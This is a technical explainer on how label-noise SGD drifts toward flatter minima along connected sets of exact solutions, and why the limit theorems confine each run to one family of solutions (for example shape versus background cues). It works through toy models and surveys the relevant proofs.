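# Drift along connected minima and the choice between separate families of solutions

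## What is the difference between drifting among solutions and choosing between them?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training searches for parameter values that make the function reproduce a given set of examples. Large networks often have far more parameters than examples, in which case infinitely many settings fit the examples exactly, and two such settings can give different outputs on all other inputs. Training is also partly random. Theorists know that once a network fits its examples, the remaining noise pushes it slowly along the set of exact fits, usually toward settings where small changes to the parameters worsen the fit less. It is much less clear whether this drift affects which kind of solution the network ends up with, for example one that recognises animals by their shape or one that recognises them by the scenery.

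### Training and its noise

Peyré (2025), in *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the standard formulation. Each example pairs an input xᵢ with a label yᵢ. With θ standing for all the parameters together, the training loss adds up the errors,

L(θ) = Σᵢ (f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ)²,

or uses some other measure of error in place of the square. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step it computes the gradient ∇L, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction, so that θ becomes θ − η∇L(θ). The learning rate η sets the size of the step. As η shrinks to zero the steps blend into a smooth curve, which mathematicians call gradient flow. Nothing about gradient flow is random, so the starting point alone determines the end point, and the limit map Φ is the function that takes the one to the other.

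Practical training is noisier than this. Computing the gradient over every example at every step takes too much computation, so practitioners use stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes its usual form, in which each step uses the average gradient over a mini-batch, a small random selection of examples. This gradient matches the full gradient on average but differs somewhat from it on any particular step, and that difference is the noise. Theorists often study label noise instead, where the trainer adds a fresh random error to the labels at every step. They do this partly because, with the squared loss, mini-batch noise disappears once the network fits every example, while label noise persists.

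### Why exact solutions form continuous sets

Each example imposes one equation on the parameters, f(xᵢ; θ) = yᵢ, and each equation normally reduces the dimension of the solution set by one. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2018) proves that for a smooth network with n parameters and d examples, where n is larger than d, the settings with zero loss form a smooth set of n − d dimensions, though the labels may first need an arbitrarily small change. The set could in principle be empty, but the paper rules this out for wide enough networks of a standard type. So a network with a million parameters and fifty thousand examples has 950,000 independent directions in which it can start to move without spoiling the fit.

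A simple case is a toy network with two parameters, f(x) = abx, and a single training example with input 1 and label 1. The loss is (1 − ab)², which is zero wherever ab = 1. These solutions form a hyperbola, with one branch where a and b are both positive and another where both are negative.

### Two valleys and a ridge

If the loss is height above the plane of a and b, the two branches are the floors of two long valleys, both at height zero. A ridge along the line b = −a separates them. Its lowest point, the pass, is at the origin, where the height is 1.

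For practical purposes, a set is connected if you can get from any point in it to any other along a continuous path inside the set. Mathematicians also have a slightly weaker definition, but Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, think the difference is unlikely to come up in deep learning. Each branch of the hyperbola is connected, but the two together are not, because any path from positive a to negative a passes through a = 0, where the loss is 1. A *family* of solutions is a connected piece of the zero-loss set that isn't part of a larger one, so this landscape has two families, one for each branch.

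A *barrier* is the rise in loss that a path between two solutions must cross. Every path between (1, 1) and (−1, −1), however curved, reaches a loss of at least 1. For other pairs, the barrier depends on whether the path may curve. The points (2, ½) and (½, 2) lie on the same branch, and the loss does not rise along the branch between them, but on the straight line between them it reaches about 0.32. Experimenters mostly measure the straight-line barrier because it is easy to compute. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) uses it to define a "loss basin" as a low-loss region whose members can be joined by straight lines that stay at low loss. By that definition, (2, ½) and (½, 2) are in different basins, although they belong to one family.

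Each family also has a *basin of attraction*, the set of starting points from which gradient flow ends in that family. In the example, gradient flow reaches the positive branch from every start with a + b > 0 and the negative branch from every start with a + b < 0, so the ridge is also the boundary between the two basins. Gradient flow from (2, 0) ends at about (2.06, 0.49), and from (−2, 0) it ends at about (−2.06, −0.49).

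Flatness and sharpness describe how strongly the loss curves around a solution. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes this curvature in every direction. Cooper shows that, under mild conditions, the Hessian at an exact solution has d positive eigenvalues and n − d that are zero, so the loss curves upward toward the valley walls and not at all along the floor. The trace of the Hessian is the sum of these eigenvalues. *Flatness-Aware Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2025) lists many papers that use the trace to measure flatness, and from now on "sharpness" means the trace unless another measure is named. In the example, the trace equals 2(a² + b²), which is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1). Both points fit perfectly, but adding 0.1 to b raises the loss to 0.01 at the first and to 1 at the second.

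Drift is movement along one of these floors. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, show that label noise with a very small learning rate pushes a run toward lower trace, so a run that arrived at (2.06, 0.49) would move slowly toward (1, 1). The solution gets flatter along the way, but the network's behaviour stays the same because every point on the hyperbola gives the same function, f(x) = x. Flatness and good behaviour do not always go together in large networks either. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found that common techniques for improving a network often lead to sharper solutions, sometimes with better performance on new data.

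### Shape or background

A cue is a property of the input that predicts the training label. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a classifier that can identify an object by its shape or by its background. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, a network that detects cow shapes and a network that detects grass both have zero training loss. Changing the cues separately shows which one a trained network relies on. If swapping the backgrounds at random raises the loss, the network was using the background. Lubana and colleagues base their formal definition on tests of this kind.

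Networks do learn unintended solutions. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but did no better than random guessing when the objects appeared elsewhere. It had learned to use location, and nothing in the training data indicated that it should use shape instead.

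In this example, the shape solutions may lie in one valley and the background solutions in the other. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) proposes roughly this picture, in which two equally predictive cues give two equally deep minima and training ends in whichever takes fewer steps to reach. Its evidence was the number of passes through the data that each cue needed, not a map of the landscape, and the picture could be wrong in two ways.

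Separate families of solutions can behave identically, as the two branches of the hyperbola do. *Towards Provable and Scalable Training of Quantized Neural Networks with Ising Optimization* (2025) gives a slightly richer example, a network with two neurons that must output 1 for the inputs 1 and −1. One neuron has to handle positive inputs and the other negative ones, so the zero-loss set has two pieces, depending on which neuron handles which. Every solution in both pieces computes the absolute value of x. Zhao and colleagues find the same sort of splitting in networks that only multiply square matrices together. With l layers and full-rank data, the zero-loss set has 2^(l−1) pieces, however wide the network is, and all the solutions compute the same function.

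Alternatively, a single family may contain quite different behaviours. Jacobsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Me Yet*, built a method for sampling exact solutions because such solutions agree on the training data but vary on other inputs. Choosing between families is therefore the same as choosing between cues only if someone shows that the families correspond to the cues.

### The question

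Suppose that runs on the positive branch learn shape and runs on the negative branch learn background. A training run ends up on one of these branches and drifts along it. The drift result concerns only the movement along the branch. It implies that a run on the positive branch heads for (1, 1) and a run on the negative branch heads for (−1, −1), and this would be equally true whether 99% of runs learned shape or 99% learned background.

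The noise that drives drift might also change the odds that a run ends with one cue rather than another, but the drift result does not show that it does. Drift depends on how sharpness changes from point to point along the valley floor, not on the sharpness of another valley beyond the ridge. So even if the shape valley is flatter, the drift result does not imply that noise favours shape. Noise might still favour shape because its valley is flatter, but that would require a different mechanism.

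The choice matters because training loss does not reveal it. Two runs can finish with the same loss but behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, such as a photo of a cow on a beach. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documents this in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and genomics. It shows that one training procedure can return many predictors that score equally well on familiar data and behave very differently in use, sometimes when only the random seed differs. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents to reach an object in a simple maze and found that an agent's preference between colour and shape could change when they repeated the same procedure with a new seed. Writers on AI alignment call this path dependence, which *Path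 dependence in ML inductive biases* defines as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 copies of a small Transformer on statements about the geography of cities, varying only the initial parameters and the order of the data. The final losses fell within a 5% band. Every copy then received the same further training on a new task, and accuracy on a type of question missing from that training ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Neither the initial parameters nor the data order determined the accuracy alone. When Yang and Park recombined the initial parameters and data orders of ten runs, a run's original accuracy predicted neither how its initial parameters would do with other data orders nor how its data order would do with other initial parameters. Data order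 is a form of training noise, so noise seems to have affected the outcome. But the losses were not zero, and the experiment did not establish whether the good and bad runs belonged to separate families, so it is not evidence for drift in particular.

### Where noise could still affect the choice

The families may be connected. Extra neurons tend to join sets of solutions that are separate in a smaller network, roughly because a spare neuron can take over one job while another neuron switches roles. *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ2-regularization on the loss landscape* (2026) proves this for a small network whose exact solutions form two separate pieces with two neurons and a single connected set with three or more. For deep networks, *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) cites a theorem by Nguyen that one layer with one more neuron than there are training examples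 is enough to connect all the settings whose loss lies below any given level. If shape and background solutions belong to the same connected set of minima, drift could in principle carry a run from one to the other. Whether it would depends on how sharpness changes along the route.

Noise may also carry a run over the ridge. Unlike drift, this requires moving uphill in the loss. Li and colleagues presume that it practically never happens at the small learning rates they study, because the number of steps it needs should grow exponentially in 1/η, whereas drift needs only about 1/η². But crossings may still happen in practice, since practical learning rates are not vanishingly small and some ridges are low.

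Noise may instead act before the run has entered any valley. Early in training, the loss is high and a run may still be near the boundary between valleys, where a slight push can change which one it enters. Kwok and colleagues found that changing a single weight near the start could leave two otherwise identical runs with a loss barrier on the straight line between them, while the same change later did not. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* that an analysis starting when the gradients are small and the run is already in a low-loss valley does not by itself explain how the run got there. Early noise could determine which cue the model uses without any drift along a valley floor.

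## What do the theorems about noise and flat minima prove?

The main theorems all assume that a training run has come close to an exact fit, the learning rate is small, and noise keeps disturbing the parameters. A recent review, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), describes the result as fluctuations across the zero-loss set together with a slower drift along it. The theorems differ in how much of that drift they describe and which kinds of noise they allow. They are most complete for label noise, and you can use school algebra to work out its effect in the two-parameter network f(x) = abx.

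### The two-parameter case

Most of these papers put a factor of ½ in front of the squared error, so the toy loss becomes ½(ab − 1)² and the trace of its Hessian on the hyperbola becomes a² + b². At each step, the trainer adds a random error ε to the label, where ε is +σ or −σ with equal probability. The network's error relative to this noisy label is r = ab − 1 − ε, and gradient descent replaces a with a − ηrb and b with b − ηra.

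The quantity to watch is a² − b², the imbalance between the two parameters. Multiplying out the squares shows that one step turns it into

(a² − b²)(1 − η²r²).

The terms proportional to η cancel, so gradient flow never changes the imbalance. The flow that started at (2, 0) ended at about (2.06, 0.49), and the imbalance is 4 at both points. The η² term remains, and because r is squared in it, it reduces the imbalance whatever the sign of ε. Near the hyperbola, r² averages about σ², so the imbalance falls by a fraction of about η²σ² per step.

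With η = 0.01 and σ = 1, a run from (2, 0) reaches the hyperbola within a few dozen steps. It then needs roughly 10,000 steps to get near (1.41, 0.71) and 30,000 to get near (1.05, 0.95). Without label noise, r quickly shrinks towards zero and the imbalance changes by only about 0.1% over the whole run.

In *Learning the identity*, Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a network with the same hyperbola of solutions on labels with random errors. Their runs quickly reached the curve, then moved slowly along it to (1, 1) or (−1, −1), depending on where they started. With larger steps, the drift is slightly faster than η²σ². For a two-factor model of this kind, *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) gives a rate that works out here to η²σ²/(1 − η), which is about 1% higher than η²σ² at η = 0.01.

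### From sideways jitter to movement along the valley

In a large network, the same effect comes from the shape of the valley. Let θ* be an exact fit, Δ the run's displacement from it, and H the Hessian at θ*. To a first approximation, the gradient is HΔ. In a direction across the valley with curvature h, each step therefore multiplies the displacement by 1 − ηh, which moves the run back towards the floor. The label error also adds a random displacement at each step.

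The kick for example i is ηε∇fᵢ, where fᵢ is the network's output on that example. Moving along the floor does not change fᵢ, so ∇fᵢ and every kick are perpendicular to the floor. At an exact fit, H is also the average of ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ over the examples, so steeper directions get more noise, with variance η²σ²h in a direction with curvature h.

Mathematicians call a random walk with this kind of restoring pull an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. After about 1/(ηh) steps, which is on the order of 1/η, the pull balances the kicks and the displacement settles into a stationary distribution with variance ησ²/(2 − ηh). For small η, this is close to ησ²/2 in every direction across the valley, regardless of curvature, because steeper directions have both a stronger pull and stronger kicks.

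Movement along the floor first appears with the next term in the expansion of the gradient, ½∇³L[Δ, Δ], which accounts for how the curvature changes from place to place. In a valley that gets wider towards the east, downhill from a point a little way up the north wall is mostly south, back to the floor, but also slightly east, because the same distance from the floor means less height where the valley is wider. On the south wall, downhill is mostly north and again slightly east. As the run moves between the walls, the north and south parts average out over time, but the eastward parts add up.

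The stationary distribution gives the size of this push. A displacement with variance ησ²/2 in every direction across the valley raises the average loss by (ησ²/4) tr H, and the run moves downhill on that average. Each step contributes

−(η²σ²/4) ∇tr H,

of which only the part along the floor lasts, because the walls cancel the rest. The push is tiny, but nothing opposes it. After about 1/η² steps, which is a million steps at η = 0.001, the run has moved a distance that no longer depends on η.

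### How far the proofs follow the drift

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019) first turned this reasoning into a theorem in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*. They measure sharpness by the squared length of ∇fᵢ, averaged over the training examples, which equals the trace of the Hessian at an exact fit. The theorem covers smooth networks of any width and depth trained with squared loss and label noise. If a run starts near an exact fit where sharpness has a slope along the floor, then after η^−1.6 steps it has almost certainly moved a distance of order η^0.4 and lowered the sharpness by the same order. If sharpness has no slope there, the run almost certainly stays within η^0.44 of where it started.

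This result is local. At η = 0.001, it covers about 63,000 of the million steps, and the movement it guarantees goes to zero as η does. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) point out in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* that the movement has to be too small to affect the model's predictions.

Blanc and colleagues found larger effects when they fitted small two-layer networks to 12 points in the plane. Without label noise, the fitted curve depended heavily on the starting parameters, but with it, ten different starts all led to simple curves. The length of the curve settled at about 5.2 without label noise. With label noise, the network first fitted the points and then, over a much longer time, shortened the curve to about 4.3. Unlike in the toy network, drift here changed the function as well as the parameters.

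Damian and colleagues got beyond the local result by chaining many short stretches together, each with its own reference point. They show that label-noise SGD behaves like gradient descent on a modified loss, L + λR, with some jitter around it. The two new quantities are

λ = ησ²/B and R(θ) = −(1/2η) tr log(1 − (η/2)∇²L(θ)),

where B is the number of examples in a mini-batch and log is the matrix logarithm. In practice this means that each eigenvalue h of the Hessian adds −(1/2η) log(1 − ηh/2) to R. Expanding in powers of η gives h/4 + ηh²/16 + …, so as η goes to zero, R becomes one quarter of the Hessian trace, in agreement with the push derived above. The logarithm comes from the factor 2 − ηh in the variance of the jitter. At larger learning rates it gives extra weight to large eigenvalues, and as η approaches 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue, that eigenvalue dominates R.

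Their theorem guarantees that a run that starts near an exact fit will, with high probability and within a polynomial number of steps, come close to a point where the gradient of L/λ + R is nearly zero. They divide by λ because otherwise the gradient would be nearly zero at every exact fit when λ is small. This guarantee is weaker than finding the flattest solution, since the gradient is also zero at saddle points, where sharpness still falls in some direction. The theorem also does not guarantee that the run stays near the point it reaches.

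They also tried label noise on a standard image classifier, a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. They prepared two networks that fitted all the training images but reached only 76% and 48% accuracy on new ones. Then they continued training while flipping each label with probability 0.2. The first network reached the accuracy of ordinary SGD from a random start, and the second came within 1% of it. Accuracy rose closely in step with the fall in the Hessian trace, which fits the theorem well. However, a falling trace does not show that the run stayed in one family, so the improvement might not be due to drift alone.

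### The limiting path

Li and colleagues obtained an equation for the whole path. They built on a theorem from Katzenberger's *Solutions of a Stochastic Differential Equation Forced Onto a Manifold* (1991), which concerns random processes pulled strongly towards a set of rest points. As the pull grows without limit, it confines the process to the set, and Katzenberger derived an equation for how the process moves there.

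SGD fits this description if you measure time in units of 1/η² steps. As η shrinks, the movement that noise produces in one such unit stays about the same size, while the gradient's pull grows like 1/η. To describe the slow movement separately from this pull, you can follow Φ(θ), the point that gradient flow would reach from θ, instead of θ itself. Moving along the flow does not change where it ends, so only noise can change Φ(θ). Once the run is near the zero-loss set, Φ(θ) and θ are almost the same point, so the movement of Φ(θ) closely matches that of θ.

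Noise changes Φ(θ) in two ways. A kick shifts it directly, by ∂Φ times the kick, where ∂Φ is the matrix of first derivatives of Φ. And because Φ is curved, even kicks that average to zero shift its average value, by half the second derivative times the variance of the kicks. (This correction is the basic rule of Itô calculus, the version of calculus for random processes.) The resulting equation is

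dY = ∂Φ(Y) Σ(Y)^½ dW + ½ ∂²Φ(Y)[Σ(Y)] dt.

Here Y(t) is the position on the zero-loss set after t/η² steps, Σ is the covariance of the gradient noise, and W is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. Li and colleagues worked out the derivatives of Φ in terms of the loss, which Katzenberger had not done. They proved that if Y starts at Φ of the initial parameters, then for any fixed time T, the distribution of the parameters after T/η² steps approaches that of Y(T) as η goes to zero. The theorem allows any noise covariance, but it assumes that Y never leaves the region from which gradient flow leads back to the set.

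For label noise, the equation becomes much simpler:

dY = −(c/4) ∂Φ(Y) ∇tr[∇²L(Y)] dt.

∇tr[∇²L(Y)] points in the direction in which the trace of the Hessian ∇²L rises fastest from the current position Y, and the minus sign reverses it so that the trace falls. On the zero-loss set, ∂Φ(Y) is the orthogonal projection onto the directions along the set, so it removes any movement off the set. The constant c is the ratio of noise to curvature, defined by Σ = c∇²L, and equals σ² for squared loss with one example per step. In the toy network, the imbalance decays under this equation as e^(−σ²t), which is the same rate as losing a fraction η²σ² per step.

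The equation has no random (dW) term, because the noise pushes the parameters only across the valley and only the average effect of those pushes remains in the limit. So two runs that start from the same parameters but receive different label errors follow the same path. If their final models differ, the cause must be something the limit excludes, such as a learning rate that isn't very small.

How long drift takes to matter in a network is a separate question, and Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, answer part of it. They start from what theorists call the lazy regime. In this regime a very wide network fits its data while its weights barely change, so that it behaves like a model that is linear in its parameters and learns no new features. For a network with m neurons, they define it as the period in which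 no neuron's weights have moved further than 1/√m from their starting values. They prove that with label noise, and under several conditions on the data, the width and the learning rate, every neuron has very probably left the lazy regime after

T₁ = 384 √(log m) / (σ²η²√m)

steps. Halving the learning rate quadruples this time, as one would expect from drift. The mechanism is also close to the toy example. Label noise makes the second-layer weights oscillate, and each oscillation shrinks the first-layer weights by an amount of order η².

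Zhang and colleagues also describe a second phase, in which the neurons line up with the solution that generated the data. For that phase they assume that all the weights have already become small, and they analyse gradient descent without label noise. The analyses of the two phases therefore don't combine into a proof about an entire run with label noise. In an experiment with a larger network and 64 images, training without label noise stayed close to the linear approximation, while training with label noise departed from it.

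### Other noise, other destinations

The quantity that drift lowers depends on the noise, so the label-noise results do not show that noise in general favours flat solutions. Isotropic noise has the same strength in every direction. Unlike label noise, it does not kick harder in steep directions, so the jitter there is smaller. In a direction of curvature h, the variance of the jitter is proportional to 1/h. The drift therefore depends on the relative change in each curvature, and a 1% fall in a curvature of 1,000 counts as much as a 1% fall in a curvature of 0.1.

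Li and colleagues show that under isotropic noise, drift lowers the logarithm of the pseudo-determinant, the product of the Hessian's nonzero eigenvalues. This can reverse the preference found under label noise. Suppose one solution has curvatures of 10 and 0.1 across the valley and another has 2 and 2. Label noise favours the second because its sum is lower (4 rather than 10.1), while isotropic noise favours the first because its product is lower (1 rather than 4). Isotropic noise also moves the run along the valley floor, where nothing pulls it back, so it keeps wandering at random as it drifts.

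For some kinds of noise, there may be no fixed quantity that drift lowers. Damian and colleagues give an example in which mini-batch SGD cycles forever.

The details of label noise also affect which solution training reaches. Arditi and colleagues trained two-layer linear networks to copy their input, a task with a continuous set of solutions that all compute the same function. When some outputs had noisier labels than others, the first layer's singular values, which measure how much it stretches different directions, ended up close to the fourth roots of the noise variances. When they wrote each weight matrix as a product of two matrices, which leaves the set of possible functions unchanged, the weights collapsed to zero instead. They predicted these end points by minimising the average squared gradient over the set of solutions. They don't prove that SGD converges to them, but the trained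 networks matched the predictions closely.

The measure of sharpness that noise reduces also depends on the optimiser. Practitioners mostly use Adam, a variant of SGD that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. Li, Wen and Lyu (2025) prove in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* that with label noise, Adam lowers the sum of the square roots of the Hessian's diagonal entries instead of the trace. This difference let Adam find a sparse solution from less data than SGD needed in one simple model, but it brought no advantage in another, deep matrix factorisation.

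The type of noise also changes the speed of the drift. Shalova, Schlichting and Peletier (2024), in *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection*, extended the limit theorem to a broad class of methods that add noise to training, including dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step. They found that the drift takes about 1/(ησ²) steps under dropout, where σ² is now the variance of the dropout noise, compared with 1/(η²σ²) for label noise. At η = 0.01 and equal variance, dropout's drift is about a hundred times faster. This is because dropout changes the average loss, so the average gradient already has a component along the floor. Label noise only adds a constant to the average loss, so its drift comes entirely from the second-order effect of the jitter.

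### Why mini-batch noise dies out

With squared loss, the gradient for example i is (fᵢ − yᵢ)∇fᵢ. At an exact fit, fᵢ − yᵢ is zero for every example, so every mini-batch gradient is zero. Mini-batch noise therefore vanishes, and the run stops at the first exact fit it reaches. Label noise does not vanish there, because it changes fᵢ − yᵢ from zero to −ε.

Shalova and colleagues prove this as a limit theorem for a version of mini-batch SGD that includes each example independently at random. The limiting process never leaves its starting point Φ(θ(0)), either on dropout's time scale or on the slower one of label noise. The proof is short and does not depend on the squared loss. If no example can have a negative loss and the average loss is zero, then every example's loss is at its minimum, so every example's gradient is zero. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep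 Linear Networks* (2026) describes the same effect in networks without nonlinearities, which learn their task as a series of separate components. The random movement along a component vanishes once the network has fully learned it, unless there is label noise. Damian and colleagues note that in the ResNet18 experiment, mini-batch SGD alone would not have moved away from either poor solution.

Ordinary training, however, often stops short of an exact fit, so mini-batch noise persists. Blanc and colleagues observe that label noise is equivalent to ordinary SGD on a dataset that contains every input twice, once with the label y + δ and once with y − δ. No network can fit both copies, so the random choice between them always adds noise. They suggest that a similar drift might occur without added noise if the data are hard enough to fit, but they leave this for future work. Classification with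 cross-entropy loss is an intermediate case. The loss can get arbitrarily close to zero, so the noise fades as the fit improves, but neither reaches zero at finite parameter values. The zero-loss set is therefore empty, and the limit theorems for drift along it do not directly apply.

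## Where do the proofs confine the motion to one family?

In the limit theorem of Li and colleagues, the family of solutions is an input. Gradient flow from the starting parameters determines it, and the proof then follows the run only along that family. This confinement comes from the theorem's hypotheses and the order of its limits.

### The conditions of the limit theorem

The theorem applies to a smooth set Γ of minimisers of the loss. The loss must curve upwards in the same number of directions at every point of Γ. Gradient flow from anywhere in some open region U around Γ must converge to a point of Γ, and the run must start inside U.

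Γ need not be connected. Li and colleagues mention that in an overparametrised network it may have several components, and so several families. For the toy network f(x) = abx, Γ can include both branches of the hyperbola. U then consists of the two branches' basins of attraction and excludes the line a + b = 0 that divides them.

The same splitting happens in general. The limit map Φ is continuous on U, so two points of U that are close enough flow to the same family. The basins of different families therefore never touch inside U, and the ridge between them lies outside U.

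The remaining condition concerns the limiting path Y, which starts at Φ(θ(0)), where θ(0) denotes the initial parameters. Y must stay inside U and exist for the whole time interval the theorem covers. *The Marginal Value of Momentum for Small Learning Rate SGD* (2023) notes that Y exists for all time if Γ is compact, meaning closed and bounded. The hyperbola is not bounded, but label noise only lowers a² + b² along the path, so Y stays in a bounded part of the hyperbola.

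Drift can also diverge to infinity. Arditi and colleagues found this in linear networks that copy their input. If one output has no label noise, no finite solution minimises the quantity that drift lowers. That quantity keeps falling as the first layer loses one direction entirely and the second layer grows without bound.

For such cases, Li and colleagues prove a version of the theorem that covers the motion only until the path leaves a chosen compact region K. If Y leaves K before time T with probability p, then with probability at least 1 − 2p the run still stays close to Y up to the exit.

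### Why the limiting path cannot change family

Katzenberger's theorem implies that Y is continuous in time and lies on Γ at every moment. A continuous path between two components of Γ would have to leave Γ, so Y stays in the family where it started.

SGD moves in discrete steps, so at a large enough learning rate it could move from one valley to another. But Katzenberger's theorem requires the largest single jump to vanish in the limit, and Li and colleagues check that for SGD this jump is at most proportional to the learning rate η.

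The convergence also covers the whole path, not just its end point. After allowing for the initial descent, the largest gap between the run and Y over all T/η² steps goes to zero in probability, so the chance that the run enters another family's basin during that time goes to zero too. In the theorem's limit, a run therefore ends in the family that contains Φ(θ(0)), and the noise has no influence on which family that is. If 70% of random starting points lie in the basin of a shape family, then 70% of runs end there, however sharp or flat the alternatives are.

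The related theorems have the same structure. Shalova and colleagues assume that training starts near the zero-loss set, and their limiting path stays on that set at all later times, for both dropout and label noise. Their dropout result needs a second limit, in which the share of parameters dropped at each step shrinks to zero. In the theorem for Adam, Li, Wen and Lyu assume that Γ is compact and that the run starts within a fixed distance of it. They remark that with a small enough learning rate, a run that converges will be trapped near some such set. Their bound on how far averages over runs can be from the limit shrinks roughly like η^0.25, where η is the learning rate. Halving the bound requires dividing η by about 16, so the learning rate may need to be very small.

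Damian and colleagues don't take η to zero, but their theorem also requires the run to start close to an exact fit. They don't consider this a strong assumption, since very wide networks can easily reach zero loss, though they add that the solutions found this way generalise poorly in practice. The assumption matters a great deal for the choice of family, because earlier training has already determined which family the run is near.

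Their proof also shows that the loss stays low during the run. The loss at each reference point is smaller than λ = ησ²/B, and the jitter around these points stays within a distance of √λ, up to constants and logarithmic factors. So if a barrier of fixed height separates two families, a small enough λ keeps the run from crossing it during the period that the theorem covers.

### What disappears as η goes to zero

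The limit theorem fixes T and lets η shrink, with the run lasting T/η² steps, which is just long enough to see drift. Suppose the chance of crossing a barrier is e^(−1/η) at each step, and take T = 1. At η = 0.1 the run has 100 steps and the expected number of crossings is about 0.005. At η = 0.01 it has 10,000 steps, but the expected number of crossings is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁰. This number goes to zero in the limit while drift remains, even if every run would cross given enough time.

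Li and colleagues write only that a low learning rate "presumably" rules out jumps between basins. They wanted a mechanism within a single basin that could explain the experimental finding that small learning rates can lead to equally good solutions if training lasts longer.

The exponential crossing time is only presumed for label noise. *On Learning Rates and Schrödinger Operators* (Shi, Su and Jordan, 2020), which they cite for it, proves it for noise that has the same strength everywhere and in every direction, and label noise doesn't have this property. *Exponential escape efficiency of SGD from sharp minima in non-stationary regime* (2021) derives a time exponential in the batch size divided by η for a Gaussian model of mini-batch noise, which is closer but still a different case.

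In the drift limit, the starting point completely determines the family. But if you fix η and let the run go on forever, the distribution of the parameters in the model of Shi and colleagues settles into one proportional to e^(−2L/η), whatever the starting point. A real run with η = 0.1 and 100,000 steps is in neither limit, and you can't predict its behaviour from either result without knowing how high the barriers are.

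The theorem also fixes the starting point before shrinking the learning rate η. A start very close to the ridge may need a much smaller η than others before the prediction becomes accurate. At any given η, early noise can send runs that start within some band around the ridge to either side. This band narrows as η falls and vanishes in the limit.

### A landscape with two lines of solutions

A small example shows what confinement means in numbers. It has two parameters, s and z, and a single training example with target 0. The model's output is

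f(s, z) = (s² − 1)(1 + z²/2 + (1 − s)²/4),

and the loss is f²/2. The second bracket is never less than 1, so the loss is zero only where s = 1 or s = −1. The solutions therefore form two parallel lines, with z free to take any value on each. Let the line s = 1 stand for solutions that use shape and the line s = −1 for solutions that use the background. Every path between them, straight or curved, has to reach a loss of at least 0.85. The lowest pass is near s = −0.21, z = 0.

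With one training example, the sharpness at an exact fit is the squared length of ∇f. On both lines the derivative of f with respect to z is zero, so the sharpness is the square of the derivative with respect to s. That derivative is 2 + z² on the shape line and −(4 + z²) on the background line. The sharpness is therefore (2 + z²)² on the shape line and (4 + z²)² on the background line. Both are lowest at z = 0, where they equal 4 and 16.

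Now add a label error of +σ or −σ at every step. By the drift equation, the average change in z per step is −η²σ² times the z-derivative of a quarter of the sharpness. This gives

−η²σ² z(2 + z²) on the shape line and −η²σ² z(4 + z²) on the background line.

With η = 0.01 and σ = 0.5, the factor η²σ² is 0.000025. Near z = 0, each step shrinks z by a fraction of 0.00005 on the shape line, so z falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) in 20,000 steps. On the background line, the fraction is 0.0001 and the same fall takes 10,000 steps. The correction for finite learning rates from Damian and colleagues shortens these times to about 19,600 and 9,200 steps.

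A run that reaches the shape line at z = 1 starts with a sharpness of 9 and gets close to 4 within 60,000 steps. A run that reaches the background line at z = 1 starts with a sharpness of 25 and gets close to 16 within 30,000 steps. It stays there, although a solution with a quarter of the sharpness is only two units away.

Drift along the shape line does not depend on the background line. Replacing (1 − s)²/4 with (1 − s)² in the model raises the lowest sharpness on the background line from 16 to 100 but leaves the drift equation on the shape line unchanged.

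This change does affect how many runs end on each line. Suppose that s starts at a value drawn uniformly from between −2 and 2, and that z starts close to 0. In the original model, gradient flow leads to the shape line from every start with s above about −0.21, which is 55% of them. In the altered model, the boundary moves to about −0.40 and the share rises to 60%. The flatter family gains these runs through gradient flow alone, since the calculation involves no noise. So even if more runs end in flatter families, that doesn't show that noise moved them there.

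In this example, a run that has settled on the background line can never cross over. At this learning rate, each step moves the output f part of the way towards the current label error, which is either 0.5 or −0.5. Near z = 0, f therefore stays between those two values, but it would have to reach about −1.31 to cross the ridge. The exponential waiting times assume noise that can occasionally produce a very long series of large pushes in one direction, so the wait can be infinite when the label errors have a fixed size.

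### What "global" means in these papers

In this literature, "global" usually means something weaker than a claim about all families at once. Li and colleagues call their analysis global because it follows the run for about 1/η² steps, longer than Blanc and colleagues did. Damian and colleagues use "global convergence" for a run that reaches the neighbourhood of a stationary point, where the slope of sharpness along the valley floor is almost zero. The "flat global minimizers" in their title are global minimisers of the training loss, so every exact fit is a global minimiser, whether sharp or flat.

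The point s = −1, z = 0 in the two-line example meets all of these descriptions. The run reaches it on the 1/η² time scale, the sharpness has no slope there, and the training loss is zero. This point is still four times as sharp as the best solution.

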